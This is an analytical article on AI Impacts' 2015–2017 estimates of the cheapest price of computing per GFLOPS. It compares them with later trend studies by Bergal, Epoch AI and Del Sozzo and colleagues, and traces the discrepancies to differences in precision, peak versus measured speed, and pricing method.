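# AI Impacts' estimates of the cheapest price of computing power, 2015–2017

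## What did AI Impacts price, and what did it find?

AI Impacts is a research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes, then turned to the risks from artificial intelligence. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the same risks. In April 2015 and again in November 2017, the group tried to find the lowest price at which anyone could buy computing speed. It estimated about $3 per GFLOPS in 2015 and between $0.03 and $3 per GFLOPS in 2017.

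AI Impacts wanted the number partly to check its long-run data on computing prices. It also thought current prices were important because they help in estimating when a brain's worth of computing will become affordable.

### Speed, precision and price

A computer stores a floating-point number as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, and a machine's FLOPS is the number of these operations it does per second. One GFLOPS is a billion operations per second, and one TFLOPS is a thousand GFLOPS. The price per GFLOPS is the purchase price divided by the speed in GFLOPS, so a $300 card that runs at 3,000 GFLOPS costs $0.10 per GFLOPS.

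The same chip has several speeds, because it works faster on shorter numbers. Double precision uses 64 bits for each number, single precision 32 and half precision 16. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out Nvidia's Tesla V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instances with Up to 8 NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPUs (P3)* lists the chip's top speed as 7.8 TFLOPS in double precision, 15.7 in single and 125 in a mixture of half and single. A seller can therefore quote prices per GFLOPS that differ sixteenfold for the same chip.

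Those figures are all theoretical peaks, calculated from a chip's specifications, and real programs seldom reach them. For measured performance, AI Impacts looked for speeds on two benchmark programs, both of which use double precision. LINPACK solves a large system of linear equations, and DGEMM multiplies large matrices. Because much of LINPACK's computation is DGEMM, the group guessed that speeds on the two differ by only about 10%.

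Cloud providers charge by the hour. To compare renting with buying, AI Impacts spreads a purchase price over three years of continuous use, or 3 × 365 × 24 = 26,280 hours, which gives an amortised price per GFLOPS-hour. Multiplying an hourly rent by 26,280 gives a figure comparable to a purchase price.

### What the prices include

For processors and graphics cards, the group counted only the price of the chip or card, not the rest of the computer. To check how much this omitted, it compared a complete rack server, which cost around $30,000 in 2015, with the four processors inside it, which cost $22,000. The server cost about 36% more. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, the page that now holds the first estimate, adds that the difference probably shrinks at larger scale.

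The prices also exclude electricity. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, three years of power for an Intel Xeon E5-2699 came to $694, or 13% of its $5,190 purchase price. The share for the American supercomputer Titan was also 13%, and AI Impacts settled on "around 10%" as a general figure. A reader objected in the comments that cooling, broken parts and maintenance staff also cost money. AI Impacts had found such costs hard to look up and suspected they were small.

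For cloud computing, AI Impacts used the lowest long-term rental price and ignored spot prices, the fluctuating rates providers charge for idle machines. For supercomputers, it used whatever construction costs it could find, which generally came without a breakdown.

In its 2015 estimate, AI Impacts paired each graphics processing unit (GPU) with a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, and added their prices. In 2017 it counted only the GPU, at the manufacturer's original recommended price.

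### The 2015 figures

The first survey covered some cloud prices and 22 machines that the group picked because they looked likely to be good value. GPUs were the best value. Six combinations of CPU and GPU, which shared many parts, cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOPS of measured speed. A GPU reaches such speeds only on regular calculations that it can run in parallel, so these prices don't apply to every kind of program.

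CPUs alone cost from $11 to $354 per GFLOPS. The cheapest was an Intel Core i5-4430, which cost $175 and reached 15.7 GFLOPS on DGEMM. The supercomputer Titan, which combined CPUs and GPUs, cost about $97 million and ran at 17.59 million GFLOPS, or $5.51 per GFLOPS. The other six finished supercomputers cost more, up to $95 per GFLOPS. An unfinished one, the L-CSC, would have cost $2.39 per GFLOPS if its early figures were accurate, making it the cheapest of all.

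Cloud computing was much more expensive. Renting from Amazon for three years cost $316 per GFLOPS. An informal comparison of providers suggested that others might charge half as much, so AI Impacts considered $160 a better estimate for cloud computing.

### The 2017 figures

For the second estimate, AI Impacts took its GPU data from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD cards, which give theoretical peak speeds. *Current FLOPS prices* lists the results by type of hardware.

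| Hardware | 2015, $ per GFLOPS | 2017, $ per GFLOPS | Speed used in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 3.22–4.17, with CPU | 0.03–0.3 single precision; 0.3–0.8 double | Theoretical peak |
| CPU | 11–354 | 0.71 | Measured, Geekbench |
| Supercomputer | 5.51 (Titan) | 2.94 | Measured, LINPACK |
| Cloud | 160–316 | 158 | Measured, Geekbench |
| Tensor processing unit | none | 0.95 (February 2018) | Unclear |

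AI Impacts' single-precision range for GPUs was $0.03 to $0.30 per GFLOPS. The low end is the price of the cheapest card at its peak speed. AI Impacts understood such peak speeds to be anything from slightly optimistic to ten times too high. A card running at a tenth of its peak speed would cost ten times as much per GFLOPS, which gives the high end.

The top of that range is well below the $3 in the headline range. The group kept $3 as an upper limit because it could not explain why its earlier GPU price had been so much higher, and thought the new one might be wrong. Supercomputers happened to cost about the same. The cheapest, China's Sunway TaihuLight, came to $2.94 based on its measured LINPACK speed. The headline range therefore runs between two conflicting estimates, and its width has little to do with how much retail prices varied.

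The CPU figure of $0.71 is shaky, as AI Impacts admitted. It is based on Geekbench, a commercial benchmark whose versions gave speeds that differed fivefold for the same machines, and the group had used the version that gave the higher speeds. A change of precision may explain part of the difference. According to Primate Labs' *Geekbench 3 Workloads* (2013), the older version multiplied matrices in both single precision (SGEMM) and double precision (DGEMM). A result from the newer Geekbench 4 on Geekbench's site lists an SGEMM speed but no DGEMM speed. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a CPU's speed, so this change would account for a factor of two out of the five. Better-tuned test code could plausibly account for the rest.

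Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's own chips for machine learning. Their $0.95 in the table is a rental price, not a purchase price. Google charged $6.50 an hour for 180 TFLOPS, and AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* calculates that this comes to about $171,000 over three years, or $0.95 per GFLOPS. Google had not made clear what precision the 180 TFLOPS referred to.

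### Why renting looked so expensive

The cloud price comes from a single machine, Amazon's c4.8xlarge. On 5 October 2017 it cost $0.621 an hour for a customer who took it for three years and paid up front. For its speed the group used a result of 97.5 GFLOPS on DGEMM, which a Geekbench user had posted in 2015. The calculation, carried through without rounding, goes:

- $0.621 per hour ÷ 97.5 GFLOPS = $0.00637 per GFLOPS-hour
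- $0.00637 × 26,280 hours = $167 per GFLOPS

The table instead gives $158, which is $0.006 × 26,280, so the hourly price was probably rounded before it was multiplied. AI Impacts also made an optimistic estimate, assuming that the hardware had doubled in speed since 2015 and that Geekbench understated its speed tenfold. This lowers the rental price to $0.00032 per GFLOPS-hour, or about $8.40 over three years (own calculation). Even so, the group concluded that renting cost a hundred to a thousand times more than buying a GPU, and that overheads could hardly explain the difference.

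But the c4.8xlarge is a CPU machine. AWS's *Now Available*, the launch note for this family of machines, describes an Intel Xeon processor with 18 cores at 2.9 GHz that can do 16 double-precision operations per cycle. If the 16 operations are per core, this gives a peak of 835 GFLOPS (own calculation). The Geekbench user got 12% of that. So AI Impacts was comparing a rented CPU at a rather poor measured double-precision speed with a purchased GPU at its peak single-precision speed.

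Amazon did rent out GPUs at the time. Its largest GPU machine, the p2.16xlarge, had 16 and cost $14.40 an hour on demand or $6.80 reserved, according to AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016). AWS's *Amazon EC2 P2 Instances are now available in Asia Pacific (Seoul)* (2017) lists its speed as 70 TFLOPS in single precision and just over 23 in double. If the reserved price still held in October 2017, renting the machine for three years cost $2.55 per GFLOPS in single precision and about $7.80 in double (own calculation).

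The rent falls from $167 to $2.55, a factor of about 65, mostly because of changes in how speed is measured. Rating the c4.8xlarge at its peak speed lowers the rent from $167 to $19.50. Switching to the GPU machine, still in double precision, lowers it by a factor of only 2.5, to $7.80, and quoting single precision lowers it to $2.55.

Renting explains only a small part of the remaining 85-fold gap between $2.55 and the $0.03 card. Three weeks after the group's price check, AWS (2017) launched machines with eight V100s and 125 TFLOPS of single-precision speed. ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100* gives a prepaid price of $136,601 for a year, and a rumoured price of about $150,000 to buy a similar server. Over three years, that is $3.28 per GFLOPS to rent and $1.20 to buy (own calculation, assuming two renewals at the same price). Renting therefore cost less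 than three times as much as buying, and the rent included electricity, cooling and repairs.

The data-centre hardware itself was expensive. The server's purchase price per GFLOPS was 40 times that of the cheapest card in AI Impacts' list, partly because the card's price leaves out the rest of the computer. AI Impacts was right that the cloud could not compete with the cheapest GPUs, but the hundred- to thousandfold difference it found does not measure how much cloud providers add to the price.

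### The gap between 2015 and 2017

The estimated price of a GFLOPS from a GPU fell by a factor of 10 to 100 in 31 months. AI Impacts did not believe the price had fallen that much, attributed the difference to "error and noise" and left it unresolved. The trend it fitted to its own data implies that the price fell by less than a factor of two in that time.

The same gap appears within single years. In the dataset behind the 2017 estimate, prices are below $1 from 2008 onwards, yet in 2015 the group could find nothing on sale for less than about $3. The passage of time therefore cannot explain the gap, and the two surveys must have measured different things. AI Impacts considered this and doubted that differences in measurement could matter so much. It was less sure in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, its blog post on the 2017 work, where it wondered whether it was using different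 metrics and "converting between them badly".

The group's own numbers suggest that it was. What follows is inference and not a finding of AI Impacts.

Precision is the largest identifiable cause of the difference. The 2015 prices rest on double-precision benchmarks, while the $0.03 is for single precision. In the 2017 table, the cheapest GPU costs $0.03 in single precision and $0.30 in double, a tenfold difference. The text above that table describes the cheapest prices as similar at both precisions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A tenfold difference is not surprising for graphics cards, since many of those in the dataset had no double precision or ran up to 32 times slower in it, according to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*.

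AI Impacts gave two different estimates of how far peak speed exceeds measured speed. On its 2017 price page, it allowed for peaks up to ten times too high, while on its page about supercomputers it put the usual excess at "closer to a factor of two". Adjusting the $0.30 price by these factors gives a range of $0.60 to $3, compared with a lowest price of $3.22 in 2015. A factor near ten would leave no difference to explain. With a factor near two, a three- to fourfold difference would remain after allowing for a small real fall in prices between the surveys.

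The CPUs in the 2015 prices might explain part of the gap if they were expensive server models. They cannot be the main cause, because a CPU would have to cost nine times as much as the GPU beside it to raise the price tenfold. Cheap CPUs add little to the price. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* includes a home-built computer from November 2013 with a low-end AMD processor and three GeForce cards, which cost $1,090.66 in total, or $0.16 per GFLOPS at peak.

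The same list includes a machine from August 2012 with four AMD Radeon 7970 cards, which cost $3,000 complete and could reach 16 TFLOPS in single precision or 4 in double. That is $0.19 per GFLOPS in single precision and $0.75 in double. If real programs ran at between a half and a tenth of the double-precision peak, the price was $1.50 to $7.50 per GFLOPS (own calculation). Changing only how performance is measured therefore moves the price of the same hardware from far below the 2015 estimate to a range that contains it.

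CPU prices support the same conclusion. They fell from $11 to $0.71, about sixteenfold, in a comparison that includes no GPUs and uses measured speeds for both years. Changes between versions of Geekbench could account for a factor of five in that drop.

The $0.03 figure may still be wrong, even as a peak price. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* reports that a new search two years later found no GPU that beat it, so either prices had stalled or the 2017 minimum was an outlier. The order of magnitude seems right, though. A reader commenting under the 2017 estimate mentioned a well-known card, the GeForce GTX 1070, at $379 for 6.5 TFLOPS, which is just under $0.06 per GFLOPS.

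### A slip in the amortised price

The 2017 headline also gives the range as an hourly price, from $1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to $1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per GFLOPS-hour. Both ends are ten times too low (own calculation):

- $3 ÷ 26,280 hours = $1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per GFLOPS-hour
- $0.03 ÷ 26,280 hours = $1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per GFLOPS-hour

AI Impacts converted the same $3 correctly in its 2015 figures, which give $1.1 × 10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour, or $1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per GFLOPS-hour. The hourly prices in the 2017 headline are ten times too low and would be correct only if the hardware ran for thirty years. The error doesn't affect the purchase prices or the cloud comparison further down the page, where the GPU price of $3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per GFLOPS-hour corresponds to a sensible $0.09 per GFLOPS.

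## How fast did AI Impacts find the cheapest price to be falling?

In March 2015, a month before its first price survey, AI Impacts estimated that price-performance, the speed a dollar buys, had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century. In 2017 it looked only at recent years and found that price-performance took 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold. A follow-up in 2020 put this tenfold time at 17, 10 or 5 years, depending on the type of operation. The tenfold time is about 3.32 times the doubling time.

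### The long-run trend

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) draws on four collections of data. Much of this data gives speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) rather than FLOPS. An instruction can be any basic step a processor takes, such as moving a number or adding two whole numbers, so there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOPS.

The longest record came from *The Progress of Computing*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (2001). It compared 107 devices, beginning with mechanical calculators, and found that performance had grown by 55% a year since 1940, a tenfold time of just over five years. In a revision with 187 devices, Nordhaus (2002) lowered the rate to nearly 50%. AI Impacts put growth at less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980, for a recent tenfold time of four years. Nordhaus's 2001 text gives a slower recent pace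 of a hundredfold per decade, or a tenfold time of five years. The two estimates may differ only because the same number was compounded differently. Nordhaus reports a 58% annual rate from a regression on logarithms, and if this rate is continuously compounded, it equals 79% a year (own calculation).

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted trends to a list of CPU prices as part of a study of brain emulation. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, and most recently every 3.5 years. FLOPS per dollar, measured on LINPACK, grew tenfold every 7.7 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years.

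Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended another MIPS dataset to 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Impacts calculated from their data that price-performance had grown by 14.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 74 years, or one every five years, and by 3.5 orders of magnitude since 2000, or one every four years. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) described the growth as still exponential, though Muehlhauser and Rieber were unsure how long it would last. AI Impacts thought the same data showed a sharp decline in the last few years.

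The fourth source was an earlier version of the Wikipedia table of cheap machines discussed above. Its prices fell tenfold every 3.9 years from 1961, and about every three years from 1997. AI Impacts called the table "dubious". It spent half an hour trying to verify the 2015 entry and could not. The price in that entry was less than a tenth of the lowest price the group had found itself.

AI Impacts settled on four years for recent decades because the sources roughly agreed. But the sources were not independent, because Nordhaus and MIRI both drew on data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and only MIRI's data and the Wikipedia table went past 2002. For the whole period since the 1940s, AI Impacts had two estimates for FLOPS, 3.9 years and 7.7, and chose 7.7 because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990 and Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds. It made no estimate of recent growth from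 Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOPS data, so the four-year figure for floating-point speed depended on the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts distrusted.

### Why a short trend needs better data

People who forecast AI often assumed that the four-year trend would continue, so in 2017 AI Impacts checked whether it had. Other computing trends had already ended. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

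Price trends are harder to measure over a few years than over several decades. Katja Grace explained on AI Impacts' blog that points on a chart spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without much harm, but over a few years the whole improvement may be only half an order of magnitude. Suppose the last price in a series is wrong by a factor of ten. The Wikipedia table covers 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, so correcting that price would change the estimated time for a tenfold fall from 3.9 years to 4.2 at most. In a ten-year series with one order of magnitude of progress, the same correction could remove the progress entirely or double it (own calculation).

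Problems with the data AI Impacts found made the rate of decline hard to estimate. *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) describes speeds quoted in "FLOPS" without explanation, many machines with no release price, and two benchmarks that gave substantially different results after what seemed to be updates.

### Ten to sixteen years

For its main estimate, AI Impacts plotted peak single-precision speed per dollar against release date. The data was mostly the same Wikipedia lists it used for the 2017 prices, plus Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The group left out many machines for lack of a price. It then read the rate of progress off the chart. The best hardware seemed to have improved by somewhere between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a whole one in ten:

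- 8 years ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude = 16 years per tenfold improvement
- 10 years ÷ 1 order of magnitude = 10 years per tenfold improvement

The range of 10 to 16 years is therefore not a confidence interval. It shows how differently one can read the same chart.

Using peak speeds affects the estimated trend less than the estimated prices. If real programs always ran at the same fraction of the peak, every price would be too low by the same factor and the rate of decline would stay the same. AI Impacts assumed that this fraction was roughly constant.

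As a check, AI Impacts used data from PassMark, which publishes benchmark scores for processors and graphics cards and lists the GPUs with the best scores per dollar. The group retrieved old copies of this list from the Internet Archive. Each copy used the prices at the time, so it could include older cards that had become cheaper.

The very best scores per dollar looked unreliable because they appeared and then vanished. If a cheap card in 2012 represented real progress, something as good should still have been on sale in 2013. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, roughly the third-best card on the list. The score per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, which means it grew tenfold about every 12 years.

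The PassMark result supports the first estimate because it uses measured scores instead of theoretical speeds and current prices instead of launch prices. Its weakness is that AI Impacts knew little about PassMark's benchmark or where its prices came from.

AI Impacts also warned that the way it looked for errors could bias its results. When a calculation gave an unbelievable result, it looked for the mistake that had caused it. Mistakes that gave believable results were more likely to go unnoticed, so the remaining errors probably favour what the group found plausible. It knew of no good remedy except to invite others to check. If it had expected the four-year trend to continue, this bias should have made the decline look faster. But once one dataset pointed to 10–16 years, a result of 12 years from the other would have looked believable too.

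### Had the trend really slowed?

Neither GPU dataset showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017. Prices fell slowly throughout, including in years also covered by the long-run datasets, which showed faster declines. AI Impacts acknowledged that a change of measure might explain the difference, though Grace thought it probably didn't. Grace also suggested that prices might have fallen faster at some point between the periods the group had examined.

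The Wikipedia table gives a reason to take the change of measure more seriously. In the November 2017 version that AI Impacts preserved, the last tenfold fall took only about 4.5 years. But the entries mix precisions. The August 2012 entry, the machine with four Radeon cards, is listed at its double-precision price, while the $0.03 for October 2017 is for half precision, on a $2,050 computer with three AMD RX Vega 64 cards. Both entries also give single-precision speeds, so it is possible to compare like with like (own calculation):

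| | August 2012 | October 2017 | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GFLOPS as listed | $0.75 (double) | $0.03 (half) | 3.7 years |
| Single precision for both | $3,000 ÷ 16,000 = $0.19 | $2,050 ÷ 38,000 = $0.054 | 9.5 years |

Two computers are too few to establish a trend, and the table may have other errors. Still, this decline looks fast mostly because of the switch to shorter numbers. Without the switch, the result is close to AI Impacts' 10–16 years.

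### The 2020 follow-up

Asya Bergal of AI Impacts repeated the study with much more data, up to January 2020, and published the results that March. Bergal used two kinds of price, both adjusted for inflation. Release prices are what manufacturers recommend when a GPU first goes on sale. Active prices are what sellers, often resellers, charge on a given date.

Bergal took the active prices from PassMark, which had 38,138 for 352 GPUs. To exclude brief bargains and tiny batches, Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of the data in each ten-day period, took the cheapest remaining GPU and fitted an exponential trend. Half-precision data was sparser, so Bergal used 30-day periods for it.

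| Tenfold time in years | Release prices | Active prices | 95% confidence interval (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 |

The single-precision series begin in 2007 for release prices and 2011 for active prices, and the half-precision series begin in 2014 and 2015, respectively. Bergal preferred active prices because she considered them closer to what buyers pay. She rounded the last tenfold time to 5 years in the headline.

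For single precision, the two kinds of price fell at different rates. Starting both series in 2011 narrows the gap only slightly, to 13.5 years against 17. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the active series started from a lower price and so had less far to fall. In early 2011, the cheapest GPU per FLOPS was the Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 but was selling for $184.90.

Based on release prices, the 2017 minimum of $0.03 per GFLOPS was still the lowest. In a Facebook group of about 750 people for posting and claiming bounties, Bergal offered $20 to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU. Nobody had claimed the reward after two months, but it was small, so this is only modest evidence that the price was the true minimum. The minimum had also stopped falling between 2009 and 2011 and then fallen again, so Bergal did not conclude that the trend was over.

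Active prices rose in 2017, which Bergal attributed to demand for GPUs from cryptocurrency miners. The rise hardly affected the single-precision trend, in which a tenfold fall takes 17 years, or 16 if the series ends in 2016. For half precision, the study reports that prices fell 14% a year before the mining boom and would take about 8 years to fall tenfold. These figures are inconsistent, because a tenfold fall at 14% a year takes about 15 years (own calculation). Both half-precision figures cover only two years.

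The confidence intervals account for scatter in the data but not for whether PassMark's prices were representative. PassMark appeared to take its prices only from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, probably the American sites. It gave no quantities, so some prices may have applied to very few cards. Companies that buy in bulk may also pay different prices. Bergal also looked at 319,147 prices on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, but used them only as a check because some were clearly wrong. For example, one card had prices from two years before its release. On their own, the Kaggle prices implied that the price of single-precision computing would take about 12 years to fall tenfold, which is well outside the interval in the table.

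### Fused multiply-add and tensor cores

A fused multiply-add computes *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction. It counts as two floating-point operations, and the processor rounds the result once instead of twice. Matrix multiplication and most of the computation in machine learning consist almost entirely of such steps.

Ordinary GPU cores can do fused multiply-adds too, and manufacturers already count each as two operations when they calculate peak speeds. The last row of Bergal's table differs from the others because it includes tensor cores, units that Nvidia introduced in 2017 and that do only fused multiply-adds. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a first-generation tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of half-precision numbers and adds a third. The product has 16 entries, and each needs four multiply-adds,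 so the core does 64 per clock cycle. The Tesla V100 has 640 tensor cores, so it does 640 × 64 × 2 = 81,920 operations per cycle. At about 1.5 billion cycles a second, this gives its advertised 125 TFLOPS (own calculation).

Bergal estimated that some GPUs with tensor cores improved price-performance about threefold (half an order of magnitude) over existing hardware. This explains most of the difference between the two half-precision trends. Over five years, a price that falls 40% a year drops about 13-fold, and one that falls 21% a year drops about 3.2-fold. The fourfold gap between them is only slightly larger than the gain from tensor cores (own calculation). The tenfold price drop in five years is therefore largely due to the introduction of a new kind of circuit, a gain that can happen only once.

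The trend is also based on theoretical speed. Bergal cites an engineer, Grigory Sapunov, who knew of nobody who had achieved such a large speedup on real tasks. If programs use a smaller fraction of a tensor core's peak speed than of an ordinary core's, the assumption that peak and real speeds rise together is wrong, and the price of speed on real tasks fell more slowly than the fit implies.

### Three precisions, three rates

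Half precision had a similar one-off gain. Nvidia's GPUs did not support it in hardware until 2016, and Bergal suspected that half-precision prices were "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip. The different types of operation compete for the same transistors, and double precision lost out. In AI Impacts' 2017 data, its price-performance did not improve for five years and then became markedly worse.

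The same ordering appears in later data. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in half precision and 31.3% in single precision. In double precision, it grew by only 4.9% a year on chips with few double-precision circuits. At these rates, speed per dollar grows tenfold in about 7, 8.5 and 48 years (own calculation). The rates are not directly comparable to Bergal's, because they describe the average data-centre GPU rather than the price frontier, and because the single-precision speeds include tensor cores from 2020 onward.

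How fast the price of a GFLOPS fell therefore depends on the type of arithmetic. In Bergal's data, the price was falling at a rate of tenfold every 5 years or so for half-precision matrix multiplications, and tenfold every 17 years or so for ordinary single-precision arithmetic. The faster rate is riskier to extrapolate because it came partly from using fewer bits per number, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such reductions can continue.

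## How do the estimates compare with Epoch AI's later data?

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, estimated price-performance in 2022, 2024 and 2026. At its rates, price-performance grows tenfold in about six to ten years, compared with 10 to 17 years at AI Impacts' single-precision rates. Much of the difference arises because the two groups measured different things. In the closest comparison, their tenfold times differ by less than three years. Prices fell less than Epoch's rates would suggest. A good-value graphics card from 2023 cost a little under half as much per GFLOPS as the cheapest card of 2017.

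### The 2022 study

For its first estimate, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs. It removed duplicates and GPUs released before 2006, leaving 470 from 2006 to 2021. Their peak single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years according to a fitted trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. This is close to the 2.5 years that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast.

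Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years means a tenfold time of 8.2 years, less than half the 17 years that Asya Bergal had found for AI Impacts. But Epoch's trend includes every card, while Bergal tracked the cheapest. Epoch also fitted a trend to only the best-value card of each month, with a doubling time of 2.95 years and a tenfold time of 9.8 years. This trend is the closest match to AI Impacts' price frontier, and the closest figure to compare it with is Bergal's 12.5 years for release prices, not the 17 years for current prices.

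Over a decade, the two headline rates amount to 17-fold and 4-fold improvements, and the two matched rates to about 10-fold and 6-fold (own calculation).

The match is still imperfect. Epoch's monthly series contains 57 cards from a period of up to 192 months, so it probably shows the best card released in a given month, even if an older one was better value. Bergal instead used the lowest price so far. Epoch's series also begins in 2006, while Bergal ignored prices from before late 2007 because their steep fall looked like a result of missing data.

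Epoch found that performance per dollar improved fastest among 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, doubling every 2.07 years. It thought this was partly because laboratories had changed what they bought. The older GPUs were only average value for their time, and the newest were among the best. Epoch therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible given its data.

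### The dispute over half precision

Epoch did not find the faster progress in half precision that Bergal had reported. For the 91 GPUs with half-precision speeds, it found a doubling time of about 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from its single-precision result. Epoch suspected that Bergal's fused multiply-add rate was unreliable because it was based on a moving minimum with only nine data points.

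Nine data points is a small sample, particularly when a new kind of circuit is introduced partway through, but it is unclear which points Epoch counted, since Bergal's fit to current prices covered about 60 periods of 30 days. Epoch's own evidence is not very precise either. Its 95% interval for half precision runs from 5.6 to 12 years per tenfold improvement, which includes Bergal's 10 years for ordinary half-precision operations and only narrowly excludes the 4.5 to 5 years for fused multiply-adds.

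Epoch also misreports the earlier estimates it compares with its own. Its table of earlier work lists Bergal's times for a tenfold fall in price as 14.7 years for single precision and 6.1 for fused multiply-adds, but AI Impacts' published page gives 17 and 4.5. The 14.7 is about halfway between Bergal's single-precision results for release prices and current prices, but the 6.1 is higher than both results for fused multiply-adds.

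### Server prices and spending

Epoch AI's next estimate covered only leading data-centre GPUs. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) implies that performance per dollar takes 8.8 years to increase tenfold. To estimate the price of each GPU, Epoch took the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, at the time of the GPU's release, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation. The result includes the cost of the rest of the server and the connections between the GPUs, which AI Impacts had left out.

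The 2026 estimate answers a different question: how much computing did the average dollar spent on AI chips buy? For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers had paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The sums cover 24 kinds of chip. Performance is measured in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ of these in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or 45% without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still showed 49% in November 2026.

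Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a period when most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending (own calculation). The trend therefore covers only one change of generation, which is a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate.

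The average can also rise without any improvement in the best-value chip. The best-value chip in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, which first appears in the third quarter of 2024. No chip had offered better value by the end of 2025, yet the average more than doubled in that time.

Epoch's unit creates another problem, because it mixes number formats. This is usually harmless: a chip that works with half as many bits runs about twice as fast, so the product stays the same. The GB300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues give these peak speeds for the B300, the GPU inside it:

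- 4,500 TFLOPS × 8 bits = 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second
- 14,000 TFLOPS × 4 bits = 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second

Epoch puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2016. The P100 reaches 19 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, or 304 trillion bit-operations per second. Measured in bit-operations, the GB300 is 184 times as fast as this with 4-bit numbers and 118 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Epoch therefore seems to have rated the GB300 by its 4-bit arithmetic, which few of the older chips could do.

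Fitting a trend to Epoch's published quarterly figures reproduces its 49% growth rate. If the GB300 is rated at its 8-bit speed instead and nothing else changes, the same fit gives 40% (own calculation), which is about a fifth lower but still inside Epoch's interval.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar rate using data on the chips themselves. They estimated that speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year in half precision and 31.3% in single precision. Those rates rise to 49.7% and 39.6% with sparsity, a feature that not every program can use. It doubles the peak speed of newer tensor cores when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

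For the fastest GPU of each year, speed per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points more slowly, because the fastest GPUs are also the most expensive. Prices are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its top products and big customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of their 102 GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis.

Their first main criticism of earlier studies, of two, is that those studies mix precisions. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes a thousandfold gain in speed from 2016 to 2024, but the starting figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the final one is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers and sparsity account for a factor of about eight in that gain (own calculation).

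The other criticism concerns which machines to count. Epoch's studies from 2023 and 2024 covered some 170 devices, many of them seldom used, and treated tensor cores separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because they compete for space on the same chip. The choice matters a lot for raw speed, where they found 62% annual growth in half precision and Epoch found 36%. It matters less per dollar:

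- half precision: 41% a year against Epoch's 30%
- single precision: 31% against 30%

They also fault the economist Martin Baily and colleagues for ignoring tensor cores and mixing desktop and data-centre GPUs. Baily's study found the price of computing falling by 24% a year, equivalent to price-performance growing by 32% (own calculation). So three studies with different samples and methods found single-precision price-performance growing by about 30% a year.

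One-off gains account for much of the higher half-precision rate, as they did in Bergal's data. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, half-precision circuits and then tensor cores made the top GPUs roughly ten times faster. Growth of 40.8% a year from 2007 to 2025 amounts to a roughly 470-fold increase. Without that tenfold speedup, the increase would be 47-fold, or 24% a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 11 years instead of 6.7 (own calculation). Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the same pace.

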